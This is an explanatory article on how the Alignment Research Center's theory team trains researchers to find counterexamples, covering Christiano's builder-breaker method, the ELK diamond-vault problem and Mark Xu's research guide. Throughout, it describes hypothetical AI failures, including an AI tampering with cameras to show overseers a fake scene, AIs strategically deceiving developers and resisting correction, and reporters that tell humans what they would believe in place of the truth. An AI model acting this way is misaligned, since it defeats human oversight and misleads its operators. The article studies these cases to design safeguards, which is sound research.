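# How the Alignment Research Center's theory team trains researchers to find counterexamples

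## The theory team and its search for counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on how to make future AI systems act as people intend. Its researchers work largely on paper and at whiteboards. One researcher proposes an algorithm, then someone, often the same person, looks for a counterexample, which is a specific case, real or imagined, where the algorithm does not do what its author wants. Newcomers learn by doing the same. MATS, a program that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors, described ARC's projects in an August 2026 page for applicants, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. The tasks on offer include finding counterexamples to existing proposals.

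### What ARC is trying to prevent

ARC uses "alignment" to mean building an AI system so that it tries to do what its operators want, which researchers call intent alignment. An aligned system can still make mistakes, such as getting a sum wrong, and a highly capable system is misaligned if it pursues some other goal. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They adjust a huge number of internal settings until its outputs score well, but they cannot tell from the scores what the system is trying to do. ARC expects that scaling up present techniques far enough would produce severe misalignment. It grants that practitioners may adapt before anything catastrophic happens, but argues that having better methods early would still lower the risk.

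In his essay *My research methodology* (2021), ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, focuses on the worst possible failure, which he calls egregious misalignment. An AI is egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct its behavior. This excludes many common complaints about AI systems, such as careless errors. The narrow target suits a theorist because Christiano finds this kind of failure strange and has a strong intuition that people who really understood what they were building could avoid it altogether.

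### The team since 2021

*Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC in April 2021 as a new non-profit for intent alignment research. Christiano had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. At the end of the year, ARC had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and planned to hire one or two more in early 2022, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!*. By mid-2023, the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* listed three permanent members of the theory team. The third was Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher with a doctorate in set theory. Between zero and three temporary members worked alongside them. The name "theory team" distinguished the group from ARC's evaluations team, which left in 2023 and became METR.

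Christiano later went into government and says he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute. Hilton ran ARC for part of the time that followed, and MATS's December 2025 profile *Jacob Hilton* lists him as its executive director. Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, and Hilton is now vice president of research.

On September 20, 2026, the team page of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. MATS had named the same five as mentors in August, so the page shows no new arrival since Christiano's return. Departures are harder to date. Xu is no longer on the list. George Robinson, a number theorist by training, had left ARC by August, according to MATS's *George Robinson*, and wants to lead related research in London. Eric Neyman may also have left, since the September list omits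 him, but his own website still placed him at ARC in late July. In November the front page of ARC's blog carried research posts and no staff news that would settle the question.

Christiano now also sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and on its Safety and Security Committee, as he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). In mid-November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still introduced him as head of ARC in *Paul Christiano* (2026). In a group of five, one person's absence can noticeably change whom a newcomer gets to argue with.

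### The worst-case standard

Most ideas for preventing egregious misalignment depend on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knows: what large networks will learn, how they will behave in unfamiliar situations, and how both will change as the networks grow. ARC makes pessimistic assumptions about these unknowns instead of extrapolating from experiments on today's systems. Hilton's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), calls the resulting procedure "builder-breaker" because a builder proposes an algorithm and a breaker looks for a counterexample.

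The exchange follows a worst-case standard. ARC rejects an algorithm if anyone can tell a plausible failure story about it, however unlikely the story is. A failure story is an account, in as much detail as needed, of how the algorithm leads to an AI that is either badly misaligned or uncompetitive. Uncompetitive AIs count as failures because an AI that does nothing would deceive nobody, but developers would choose something more useful and the problem would remain. Christiano considers a story plausible if he sees no contradiction between its events and anything he knows about the real world.

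Christiano's simplest example concerns an AI that learns to predict what a set of cameras will show if it carries out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would earn high ratings. If the AI's model of the world is better than the raters', there may be a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and shows the raters an invented scene, more attractive than anything that could really happen. If such a plan exists, the search will choose it. Christiano did not know if or when this would occur in practice, though he thought it pretty likely eventually. The odds hardly matter for his purposes. The failure story is coherent, so rating videos fails the standard, and he looks for another algorithm.

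This standard is far higher than the one engineers normally set themselves, and Christiano concedes that it may be impossible to meet. He gives three reasons why aiming for it could still make research easier.

The most practical reason to search for counterexamples is speed. It usually takes less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice, so ARC can discard most ideas without writing any code. Hilton similarly says that worst-case assumptions are meant to create a feasible iteration loop for theoretical work. A theorist who had to wait for the next generation of AI systems to test each idea could test very few.

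Christiano also values toy cases, examples simple enough to write down completely and work through by hand. An algorithm that has to work everywhere has to work in these cases too, so a failure in a simple or extreme case counts fully against it, even if the case is unrepresentative. Toy cases probably matter more to a beginner than to Christiano, since they require no computing cluster and little experience with real networks.

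His remaining reason is that the work doesn't depend on forecasts. Researchers who have spent years imagining a very wide range of failures have a fair chance of finding an algorithm that still works if AI takes an unexpected form or arrives sooner than expected. They can work without first agreeing on when powerful AI will come or what it will look like.

This approach will look familiar to theoretical computer scientists, who routinely ask for an algorithm that succeeds on every input. Christiano considers the practical alignment problem messy but the worst-case version closer to a theory problem, and he observes that people surprisingly often either solve theory problems or learn clearly why they can't. In 2021 he put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If the search failed, he hoped it would still produce some "hard cases", simple situations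 in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. He also counts a convincing account of why alignment might be impossible as a success.

### What the standard can miss

ARC acknowledges on its home page that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Suppose networks trained in the ordinary way nearly always stored certain facts in an easily readable form. An algorithm could rely on that regularity and work every time anyone used it. But a breaker at ARC would describe a network without the regularity, and the builder would have to repair the algorithm or drop it.

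By 2021, critics had raised a version of this worry with Christiano. They said his stories featured networks doing things no real network would do, such as simulating physics at a low level or making deductions from a list of axioms. He replied that capable systems will probably take some steps resembling these, and that he had seen no alignment scheme that works *because* a network is complicated. He doubts that a technique that fails on simple thinking will succeed on complex thinking. This is a fair answer about complexity, but it is weaker against the possibility that training reliably produces some particular helpful feature, because a scheme could then depend on that feature without depending on complexity.

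In a related criticism, a commenter on Hilton's 2024 overview argued that what happens inside neural networks probably depends on special facts about the world and about learning, and that researchers will come to understand it by studying those facts one phenomenon at a time. The commenter liked many of ARC's ideas but wanted more experiments and a less ambitious framing. The ARC researcher who replied called this probably the best critique of the agenda in years and did not claim to rebut its central concern. However, the researcher noted that mechanistic interpretability, a more hands-on effort to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts, had so far done little to beat simple baselines on practical tasks. As of 2024, neither side had a method that clearly worked better.

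Christiano wanted theory and experiment to proceed in parallel, partly because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He expected that even a very good algorithm on paper would need far more applied effort than theoretical effort before anyone could use it.

Christiano describes the problem statement as "incredibly imprecise", since nobody has said exactly what makes a story plausible or which assumptions about reality an algorithm may use. This imprecision directly affects training because two competent people can disagree about whether a counterexample counts.

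### Why judgment is hard to teach here

Settling such disagreements takes research taste, the ability to judge in advance which problems, algorithms and counterexamples are worth pursuing. A breaker with good taste can distinguish a strange story that exposes a real obstacle from one that merely exploits a careless definition. A builder needs taste to decide whether to patch a broken algorithm or abandon its whole family, a choice that may use up months of work.

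In much of machine learning, a beginner can improve this judgment by running experiments, such as training two competing methods and comparing their scores. ARC's theorists can seldom do that, because many of their proposals concern systems that nobody has built, and some are too loosely specified to run. A good counterexample gives quick, definite feedback, but a beginner learns much less from failing to find one. The algorithm may be sound or the search may have been poor, and the two feel the same to the person searching.

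Some ambiguity remains even for experts. Christiano does not expect a proof that any alignment algorithm is safe. At best, he foresees convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure story. The strength of that evidence depends on how good those people are at finding failures. If ARC trains weak breakers, a bad algorithm can survive for a long time and look better the longer it survives.

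Loosely defined problems make the teaching harder still. According to MATS, ARC prefers applicants who can do productive research "in the absence of formal problem statements". In the 2026 ARC post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer writes that the team has no clear definition of "mechanistic", although the word is central to its work. He also says the team does not fully understand how to find and use structure in a network for even one non-trivial problem. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and treats continued failure to find them as a serious warning sign.

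Some of the current work is easier to check. Since about 2025, the team has organized much of its research around the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that one can use a program's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. A newcomer who designs a method for making such estimates can run it on a small network and see whether sampling does better. This test shows whether the method works on that network, but not whether the problem was worth choosing.

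### The evidence about the training

ARC has published no curriculum, so the evidence about how it trains people comes from essays on method, hiring notices and pages for prospective mentees. These are good evidence of what ARC asks for and intends to provide, but nearly all of them were written by ARC's own researchers or to attract applicants. A plan for weekly meetings with a mentor, for example, does not show what happens in those meetings.

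First-hand reports are few. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a physicist's two weeks there in December 2025 as Winer's guest. The hosts supplied small research projects that suited a background in statistical physics. ARC seemed to the physicist to run much like an academic computer science lab, with individual projects, regular meetings about stuck problems, papers and talks. People argued at the whiteboard about hard combinatorics problems, which the physicist found "astonishingly concrete" for a group with a reputation for abstraction. An outsider with the right mathematics can evidently start on a real problem within days. But the physicist was an enthusiastic guest, stayed for a fraction of the usual ten-week trial, and ended the account by encouraging readers to apply. The account does not follow any single idea from proposal to counterexample, or describe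 how a senior researcher corrects a junior one's judgment.

ARC has also published no data on outcomes, such as whether newcomers get better at finding counterexamples or how they compare with similar people who trained elsewhere. Such data would be hard to interpret. The team takes only a handful of people at a time and selects them for mathematical ability, so a former visitor who goes on to do excellent research might well have done so without the training.

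## Proposing an algorithm, then describing how it fails

ARC's working routine is easiest to see in two documents from 2021, because both record the ideas that failed. In *My research methodology*, Christiano sets out the routine and applies it to three algorithms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, then spent a whole technical report on one problem, with a builder and a breaker taking turns. (Ajeya Cotra worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and collaborated on the writing.)

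### What Christiano does at each impasse

Christiano starts from an "unaligned benchmark", an ordinary way of training a useful AI with no protection against misalignment. An alignment algorithm has to match the benchmark's usefulness at a similar cost, without the danger of misalignment. He keeps a list of candidate algorithms and another of stories about how they fail, and his next step depends on where he is stuck.

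Sometimes Christiano has a promising class of algorithms and no failure story. He then looks for a counterexample to the whole class, since a good one can rule out every version. If he can't find one, he switches from breaker to builder and makes the algorithm more specific. For example, "train assistants to help people check the AI" is hard to break because its defender can always switch to another version. Once the builder has specified what the assistants learn from and what they report, the breaker can look for a case where that version fails. If Christiano has a precise algorithm and still can't tell a failure story, he thinks researchers should implement it and see how it works in practice.

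More often, every algorithm he has looks broken. He then goes back through the failure stories and tries to design an algorithm that handles the difficulties in them. If he can't think of one, he adds concrete detail to the stories, checks whether they contradict anything he knows about the world, and discards any that do. He may also find an assumption that would make alignment possible if it were true, in which case he can adopt it openly and drop the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly the idea that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence.

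If the stories hold up and he still has no algorithm, he tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment fails in some hard case. The loop can end with either an algorithm nobody can break or an explanation of why nobody has found one. The explanation would also help experimenters, since it might identify the facts about real AI systems that any working method must rely on.

Christiano gives no rule for how long to stay at one impasse before trying the next move, so a beginner following the procedure has to guess.

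### Testing a counterexample

Failure stories can be wrong, and Christiano checks one in his third worked example. The algorithm is imitative generalization, which he had hoped would fix iterated amplification, an earlier family of proposals.

In iterated amplification, people train AI assistants to help them judge another AI's plans, for instance by pointing out consequences they had missed. In Christiano's failure story, an AI finds its model of the world by searching through many possible models of physics. The resulting model makes valuable predictions about events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. But the search took far more computation than the AI performs when in use, and there seems to be no way to divide the search into pieces that an assistant could check. Developers fall behind if they refuse to use the model, but if they use it, they may approve a plan in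 which off-camera computers take over the cameras.

Imitative generalization restricts the search to models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, rather than accepting any model that predicts the video. The chosen model must seem plausible to that person and let them predict the next frame. Researchers hope it will also let the person tell whether someone has hacked the camera.

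To break this algorithm, Christiano imagines an AI that models the world as atoms and predicts what people do by simulating the atoms they are made of. He also supposes that the recorded video is easy to read off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. A model made of physics plus that reading procedure predicts every frame. Adding an explanation of how atoms relate to people or cameras would make the model more complicated, and so less probable to begin with, without improving its predictions. The search therefore leaves the explanation out, and the person gets perfect predictions but can't tell whether the video shows what really happened.

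This couldn't happen, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. The story is inconsistent, so for now it doesn't rule out imitative generalization.

Christiano then revises the story so that the AI doesn't need to simulate everything in full detail. It can reason about parts of the world in a rough, high-level way and still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or alien to them. Explaining how those concepts relate to human ones would still add complexity without improving the predictions, so the search omits the explanation. Christiano has thought about this version enough to believe it could probably happen, and he returns to improving or replacing the algorithm.

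The algorithm's failure did not depend on the impossible detail in the counterexample. Someone who rejected the counterexample because of that contradiction would have kept a broken algorithm, so a builder who finds an inconsistency should check whether the failure depends on it.

Christiano included this exotic story partly to show how far he will stretch "plausible". He expects stories to feel stranger as they become more concrete, and he accepts that strangeness until a story contradicts an assumption about reality that a builder might want to use in an alignment method. Then he wants the builder to state the assumption and explain why it excuses the failure.

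### How convincing a story has to be

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the general method, asked in the essay's comments how Christiano knows when a failure story is compelling enough for him to go back to looking for algorithms. Shah was thinking of iterated amplification. Around 2016, people had objected that it would struggle to translate between two languages if each person involved knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later failure story was mostly a clearer and more general statement of the same objection, and he wondered why the objection had not been enough the first time.

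Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", so his bar is low. He admitted that he could probably always have told some story about how amplification might fail. But until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He had hoped to use amplification to carry out the learning process itself, and had not yet worked out exactly what an overseer would need to know for the system to be safe. He added that there is no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

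By this account, a plausible failure story shows only that the current version of the algorithm is inadequate, and Shah was asking for more than that. It doesn't settle whether the builder should patch the algorithm or abandon the approach. Christiano kept patching this algorithm for some time after he could describe how it might fail.

In a later exchange, Shah raised another difficulty with the low bar. The story "the algorithm didn't work and then everyone died" is consistent with everything we know. It is also always possible to tell a slightly more detailed story, in which a trained AI has learned a habit that works in every situation its designers considered but fails in one they missed. Christiano said he starts from roughly that point, then tries to say what the AI learned, why it did well in training and why it later does something terrible. He may try to rule the story out by showing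 that training would favor some other, harmless behavior. He adds detail wherever the story looks weak, but only a limited number of times, because nobody can fill in a billion parameters one by one.

Christiano agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah said he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions yet. Shah was an experienced researcher and sympathetic to the method, so if he couldn't apply it from the written description, a newcomer probably can't either, at least without watching someone do it.

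### The diamond in the vault

The exchange in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is easier to follow because the breaker has a more clearly defined job. The problem, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train an AI to report what it knows, including facts its human overseers cannot check.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. As in Christiano's camera example, the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos people would like. Many of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it safely on its pedestal.

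The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training the reporter is the difficult part.

They work mostly with a toy case in which both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, called nodes, with probabilities attached and arrows showing which nodes depend on which others. The predictor's net might have a node for each position in space, recording what is there. A person's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

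Two reporters matter in this case. The direct translator computes each human node from the relevant predictor nodes. It searches the positions for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted footage, to infer what a person watching would believe. If the thief has taken the diamond but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

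Each round of the exchange has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor and the people reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can dispute the scenario, either by asking for more detail until an inconsistency appears or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

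If the builder wins the dispute, the breaker looks for another test case. Otherwise the builder needs another algorithm, though in practice the builder can often revise the desired reporter first.

The breaker wins only if the AI understands the question, its answer is unambiguously false, and it has the information to know better. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake makes a good counterexample, but one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues also leave aside a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana", since they think realistic training methods would rule it out. These restrictions keep the breaker from winning with the trivial story, but they don't settle Shah's question in general.

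### Better training data

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and label the recordings correctly. Training adjusts the reporter to match their answers, and the builder hopes it will keep answering honestly when situations become too complicated for people to understand. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already represents what is happening, and translating that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

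The breaker's counterexample is the human simulator. In the easy cases, a person watching the video reaches the right answer, so the human simulator and the direct translator both get perfect scores, and nobody knows which one training would find. If the people labeling the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* mostly assumes perfect labels after this, since the problem is hard enough without errors. The builder's next proposal therefore needs labels from someone who knows more than the viewer.

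In the next proposal, one such person, a trusted operator, runs the vault's machinery, tries to fool the people watching and then labels the recording. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this viewer now gives wrong answers in training, while the direct translator gives right ones.

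The breaker only has to imagine a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, one who checks for all hundred flaws, or for as many as the reporter's computing time allows. This reporter would match the operator's labels, because the operator's trick used ideas that people already have. It would fail to detect a trick only when the predictor had also failed, and then the direct translator would be wrong too. Later, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human understands, and this reporter would not detect it. The operator knew where to look, but the builder needs labels that draw on knowledge people don't have.

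So the builder proposes using AI assistants to supply the knowledge. The assistants do scientific research, explain the results, and help the operator use them to run the vault. Nobody knows how to guarantee that the assistants will be honest and work as well as anyone could hope, but Christiano and colleagues assume they will, to see whether the proposal would fail anyway.

The proposal fails because it might take too much computing. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network's settings during training, found the predictor's model directly. Research that people can follow might need more computing to reach the same knowledge. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computing to train. ARC is looking for a method that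 needs only a little more computing than the unaligned benchmark. Within that limit, people's understanding could lag behind the predictor's, and a human simulator with the best available human understanding would fit every label.

The builder could still defeat this counterexample with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn. Unless the builder has such an argument, the breaker can answer "no" every time the builder asks whether people could discover some fact, without contradicting anything.

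The builder next proposes using gradient descent on the human side as well, which brings back imitative generalization. The algorithm searches for the change to the human Bayes net that gives people the best predictions, so people should no longer fall behind for lack of computing power. The breaker answers with a more general form of the repaired physics story, in which the best net may discard the nodes for "diamond" and "robber". People who adopt that net can predict the video, but it's unclear how they could use it to label anything else. ARC calls the task of matching the AI's concepts to human ones ontology identification, and much of its research at the time focused on it.

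People who would never have discovered the new net might still understand it once they saw it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of aliens handing over the code that simulates our universe. Working out the rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but recognizing how the code corresponds to familiar objects might take only a few. But the builder couldn't describe how people would recognize the right correspondence in whatever net the breaker chose. Better labels had made the human simulator smarter each time without ruling it out, so the builder started looking at the reporters' inner workings.

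### Penalties on the human simulator

Training normally minimizes the reporter's error on the labeled questions. A builder can instead minimize the error plus a penalty for some feature of the reporter itself. If the human simulator and the direct translator both make no errors, training selects the one with the smaller penalty. The builder therefore wants a feature whose penalty is always larger for the human simulator.

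Penalizing complexity looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a complete model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The breaker responds by making the predictor enormous. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, but the direct translator may grow as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, from rigid bodies to molecules to atoms to fields. The direct translator could eventually become the more complicated of the two.

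A penalty on computing time is harder to defeat. A very large predictor can slow down the direct translator too, but the direct translator may be able to reuse the difficult reasoning the predictor has already done. The breaker has to assume that reasoning within the human model takes fairly little computation on the training questions. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, take an extreme amount of computation to answer, but these could stump both reporters and so give neither an advantage. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. They leave open for further research whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could give the direct translator a lasting advantage in speed.

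The builder can also use the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor seems to have to calculate what happens in the vault before what the camera will show, so penalizing a reporter for using later calculations should hurt one that needs the finished video. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has calculated the theft, but the human simulator also needs the later calculations that determine whether the screen will rip and reveal the theft.

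The breaker responds by describing a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and will steal it only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the viewer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter can now save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. Training may select this shortcut if it ever helps. The penalty depended on the diamond's fate being possible to determine before the viewer's belief, and a careful enough robber can reverse that order.

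Another proposal relies on the direct translator working with few predictors. It might find the diamond by comparing node 38 with node 187, so it would produce gibberish if someone attached it to a different predictor. The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with many predictors. The builder therefore penalizes each reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

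A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorizing its own predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it is attached to a different one. Memorizing the predictor takes little information if the predictor is simple to describe. To get past the earlier penalties too, the breaker needs a predictor that is both simple to describe and huge. A low-level model of physics would work, since it simulates a vast number of atoms that all obey the same short laws.

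The breaker's job had become much harder by this point, because one test case had to satisfy conditions from several earlier rounds. The authors' last main proposal was to look for suspicious patterns in the reporter's answers across many situations. The breaker could offer only general reasons to think that a bad reporter might keep its answers consistent, an argument the authors call "very far from watertight".

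Christiano and colleagues first thought the hardest part of ELK was finding any training objective that favored the direct translator. Later, several of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that worst-case ELK has a solution, and a 25% chance of making progress within a year that would change how they saw the problem.

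ARC then invited outsiders to submit proposals. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it explained that it could still describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of, but granted that such failures might never happen in practice. It received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions. One outside idea was to keep some sensors secret from the predictor and show their readings to the people labeling the data. Christiano's counterexample was a predictor that infers the hidden sensors exist, perhaps from the operators' past behavior. The reporter can then simulate a person who sees all the readings.

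### Ranking proposals by probability

Many of these counterexamples are improbable, and some readers wondered why that shouldn't matter. One was Akash, a contest participant whose review of the ELK report appears in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, a roundup on the forum LessWrong. He found it strange that one counterexample could rule out a proposal, and would rather rank proposals by how likely they are to reduce the chance of misalignment. He asked whether ARC ever thought in those terms, for example by estimating that a method raises the chance of getting the direct translator by 2%. He also asked what ARC would do if it believed human-level AI was two years away and it still had no worst-case solution.

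Christiano and colleagues had given reasons for their standard, though Akash didn't find them compelling. One was that working on paper is fast. They also feared that a method suited to human-level AI might break down soon afterwards. If it depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people, it could fail quickly once the systems improve, possibly without clear warning and before anyone has time to develop a replacement. A high probability of success measured on today's systems would be poor protection against that.

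This is a good reason to distrust probabilities estimated from current AI, but it doesn't make them dispensable. A developer who must release something next year has to choose among imperfect methods, and knowing that they all have counterexamples doesn't help with that choice. Researchers also lose information if they apply the worst-case standard mechanically. Training on easy questions and penalizing computing time both count as failures, although ARC's researchers plainly think the penalty is closer to working.

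Christiano conceded much of this when another reader asked which penalties were likely to help in practice, answering that ARC's methodology was not well equipped to settle that question. Once he gave up on the worst case, he would rely on messier reasoning and early experiments, with ARC's list of algorithms and difficulties as one input. Akash and Christiano may therefore disagree less about how to choose a method for deployment than about what a theorist should do before that choice. Akash's question about a two-year deadline still needs an answer, because a team has to decide at some point to stop looking for an algorithm that always works.

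### Cryptography, graphs and stories about the world

Christiano and colleagues write that the builder-breaker exchange plays a role in their work similar to proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. That is a demanding role for a procedure that depends on informal stories. In *My research methodology*, Christiano defends the procedure by pointing to other fields that began the same way.

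His best precedent is modern cryptography. He describes its early method as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. Researchers only gradually turned such stories into formal definitions like semantic security, which roughly requires that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. Similarly, the developers of interactive and zero-knowledge proofs worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

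Most theoretical computer scientists get through this informal stage quickly and spend their time on precise definitions. Christiano thinks this is partly a matter of taste, since the field has become less willing to work on anything hard to formalize. He noted in 2021 that very few people were approaching alignment his way, so it wasn't clear that they had spent unusually long on it.

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, took a more pessimistic view of the same history and asked why Christiano didn't. Since cryptographers' definitions, assumptions and proofs can turn out to be wrong, he asked why anyone should trust an alignment algorithm because a few people had failed to break it. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system, and that systems are insecure mostly because builders don't make security a priority. He expected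 that he could find attacks on almost any system with a security proof, using methods the proof didn't rule out. He said he might become more pessimistic if someone walked him through cases where careful analysis had failed in subtle ways. Neither of them worked through a case, so his claim about what theorists can find remained an expectation.

Christiano also compares his stories with the hard cases that theorists use to test ordinary algorithms. A theorist might ask what happens if a graph (a set of points joined by lines) consists of two dense clusters with only two lines between them. The theorist explains informally how the algorithm would fail and then thinks about how to fix it, usually without writing the graph out. In both fields, he says, people learn to tell vague stories well by repeatedly making them more precise and seeing what changes.

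But Christiano concedes that nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a theorist can specify a graph by listing its points and lines, because too much is happening in the story. This difference is important because it means the theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded. Christiano considers it mostly a difference of degree, since the part of a story that matters can often be made exact. For an AI that reasons by logical deduction, he could specify the formal language, the order in which the AI searches for proofs and how this leads to misalignment in a toy case. Christiano and colleagues were unusually exact in one appendix to the ELK report, where they set a counterexample in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules.

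## Mark Xu's guide to doing theoretical research

Readers of Christiano's essay and the ELK report learn to propose algorithms and look for counterexamples, but they may still not know how to do this day to day. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, tried to supply the missing steps in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, published in August 2022. He says most of it came out of long conversations with Christiano. The guide describes the method as Xu had learned it and is the closest thing to a written lesson that the team has produced.

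Xu thinks theorists work much as experimenters do. They explore some data, form a hunch about what is going on, state a hypothesis that captures the hunch and try to refute it. Their data are thought experiments, toy cases and calculations. Xu thinks too many people instead picture someone alone in a room waiting for a brilliant insight, a view he illustrates in the essay's opening dialogue, where a Mr. Potter asks where new algorithms come from and is told that nobody knows. Xu admits that good feedback is harder to get from theory than from experiments, but thinks there is enough for steady progress.

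### Tao's account of progress in mathematics

To show that even pure mathematics advances like this, Xu quotes a 23-step story by the mathematician Terence Tao about how people typically solve a major problem. A mathematician solves a toy case with some method, A, and finds that A also handles a few similar cases. A turns out to depend on a property, P, that all these cases share. The mathematician guesses that every case has P, but then finds a family of counterexamples and tries to solve the simplest one. When A can't be adapted, the mathematician notices a resemblance to a problem in another field and borrows the method, B, that worked there.

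After several years of this, mathematicians have a collection of methods with known strengths and weaknesses. Eventually, every known toy case has one of two properties, each of which makes it solvable by one family of methods. Mathematicians then conjecture that every case has one of these properties. If proving the conjecture would settle the original problem, it gives them a better problem to attack, and they repeat the same steps on it. At some point a new method solves an important special case, and mathematicians extend it to the rest.

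In this story, a mathematician who finds a counterexample learns what method A was relying on and gets a small, definite problem to try next. The counterexamples from ARC's breaker are supposed to help the builder in the same way.

In *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, Tao (2007) likewise calls the picture of the lone genius charming but wildly inaccurate for modern mathematics. He was advising graduate students and may have wanted to encourage them, but his description of results building on decades of earlier work fits the 23 steps.

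More recently, Tao has worried about the supply of open problems that this kind of progress depends on. In a passage reposted by the blogger Willison (2026), he warns that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project reaches its full potential. ARC's researchers are probably less exposed to this than most mathematicians because they invent many of their own toy cases.

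### Deciding what should happen

Xu imagines a researcher who wants an algorithm for some task, such as ELK, that works in every situation. The researcher moves between four modes of work: deciding what should happen in real cases, carrying those decisions over to toy cases, stating a general algorithm, and finding a case that the algorithm gets wrong. In practice, the researcher does all four at once with changing emphasis, and commonly spends a day or two mainly on one. Xu would start to worry after about three days, because he would have gone too long without the feedback that comes from switching. He doesn't explain why he chose three days, but the threshold gives beginners a warning sign they can notice without using judgment, and Christiano's essay has nothing comparable.

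In the first mode, Xu picks a situation and asks what doing the task well would look like there. He more or less solves the task by hand in many examples until he has a feel for it. He keeps asking whether he could be more specific, perhaps by writing pseudocode (a rough program in near-ordinary language), because vague thinking often hides structure the algorithm will need. If he believes an outcome is bad, he tries to tell a story in which it does real harm, such as one where tampering with sensors ends in murder. He looks for assumptions that would guarantee a good outcome, and for a part of the difficulty he can handle separately. He also asks what he would want if something weird were going on.

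For ELK, the team began with an AI that models the world as low-level physics and another that reasons in logical sentences. Xu suggests also considering Stockfish, a chess program that searches through moves and replies. It isn't obvious what an honest report of Stockfish's knowledge would contain beyond the best line of play it has found. He counts the Game of Life example in the ELK report as a small breakthrough because it gave the team one case where they knew extremely precisely what they wanted.

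This mode should produce a handful of such cases, precise enough to settle later arguments about whether an algorithm works. Xu is comfortable not knowing what he wants in most other cases. The only sign he names that a researcher is stuck here is the passage of time.

Xu recommends trying to go straight from these cases to an algorithm, which he calls a "potshot" algorithm. The problem may turn out to be easy, just as a student can sometimes solve a math exercise by manipulating symbols without understanding the proof. If the potshot fails, the researcher learns what the main barriers are. Xu often writes out the algorithm and its counterexample in full, even when he doesn't expect the extra detail to change his conclusion.

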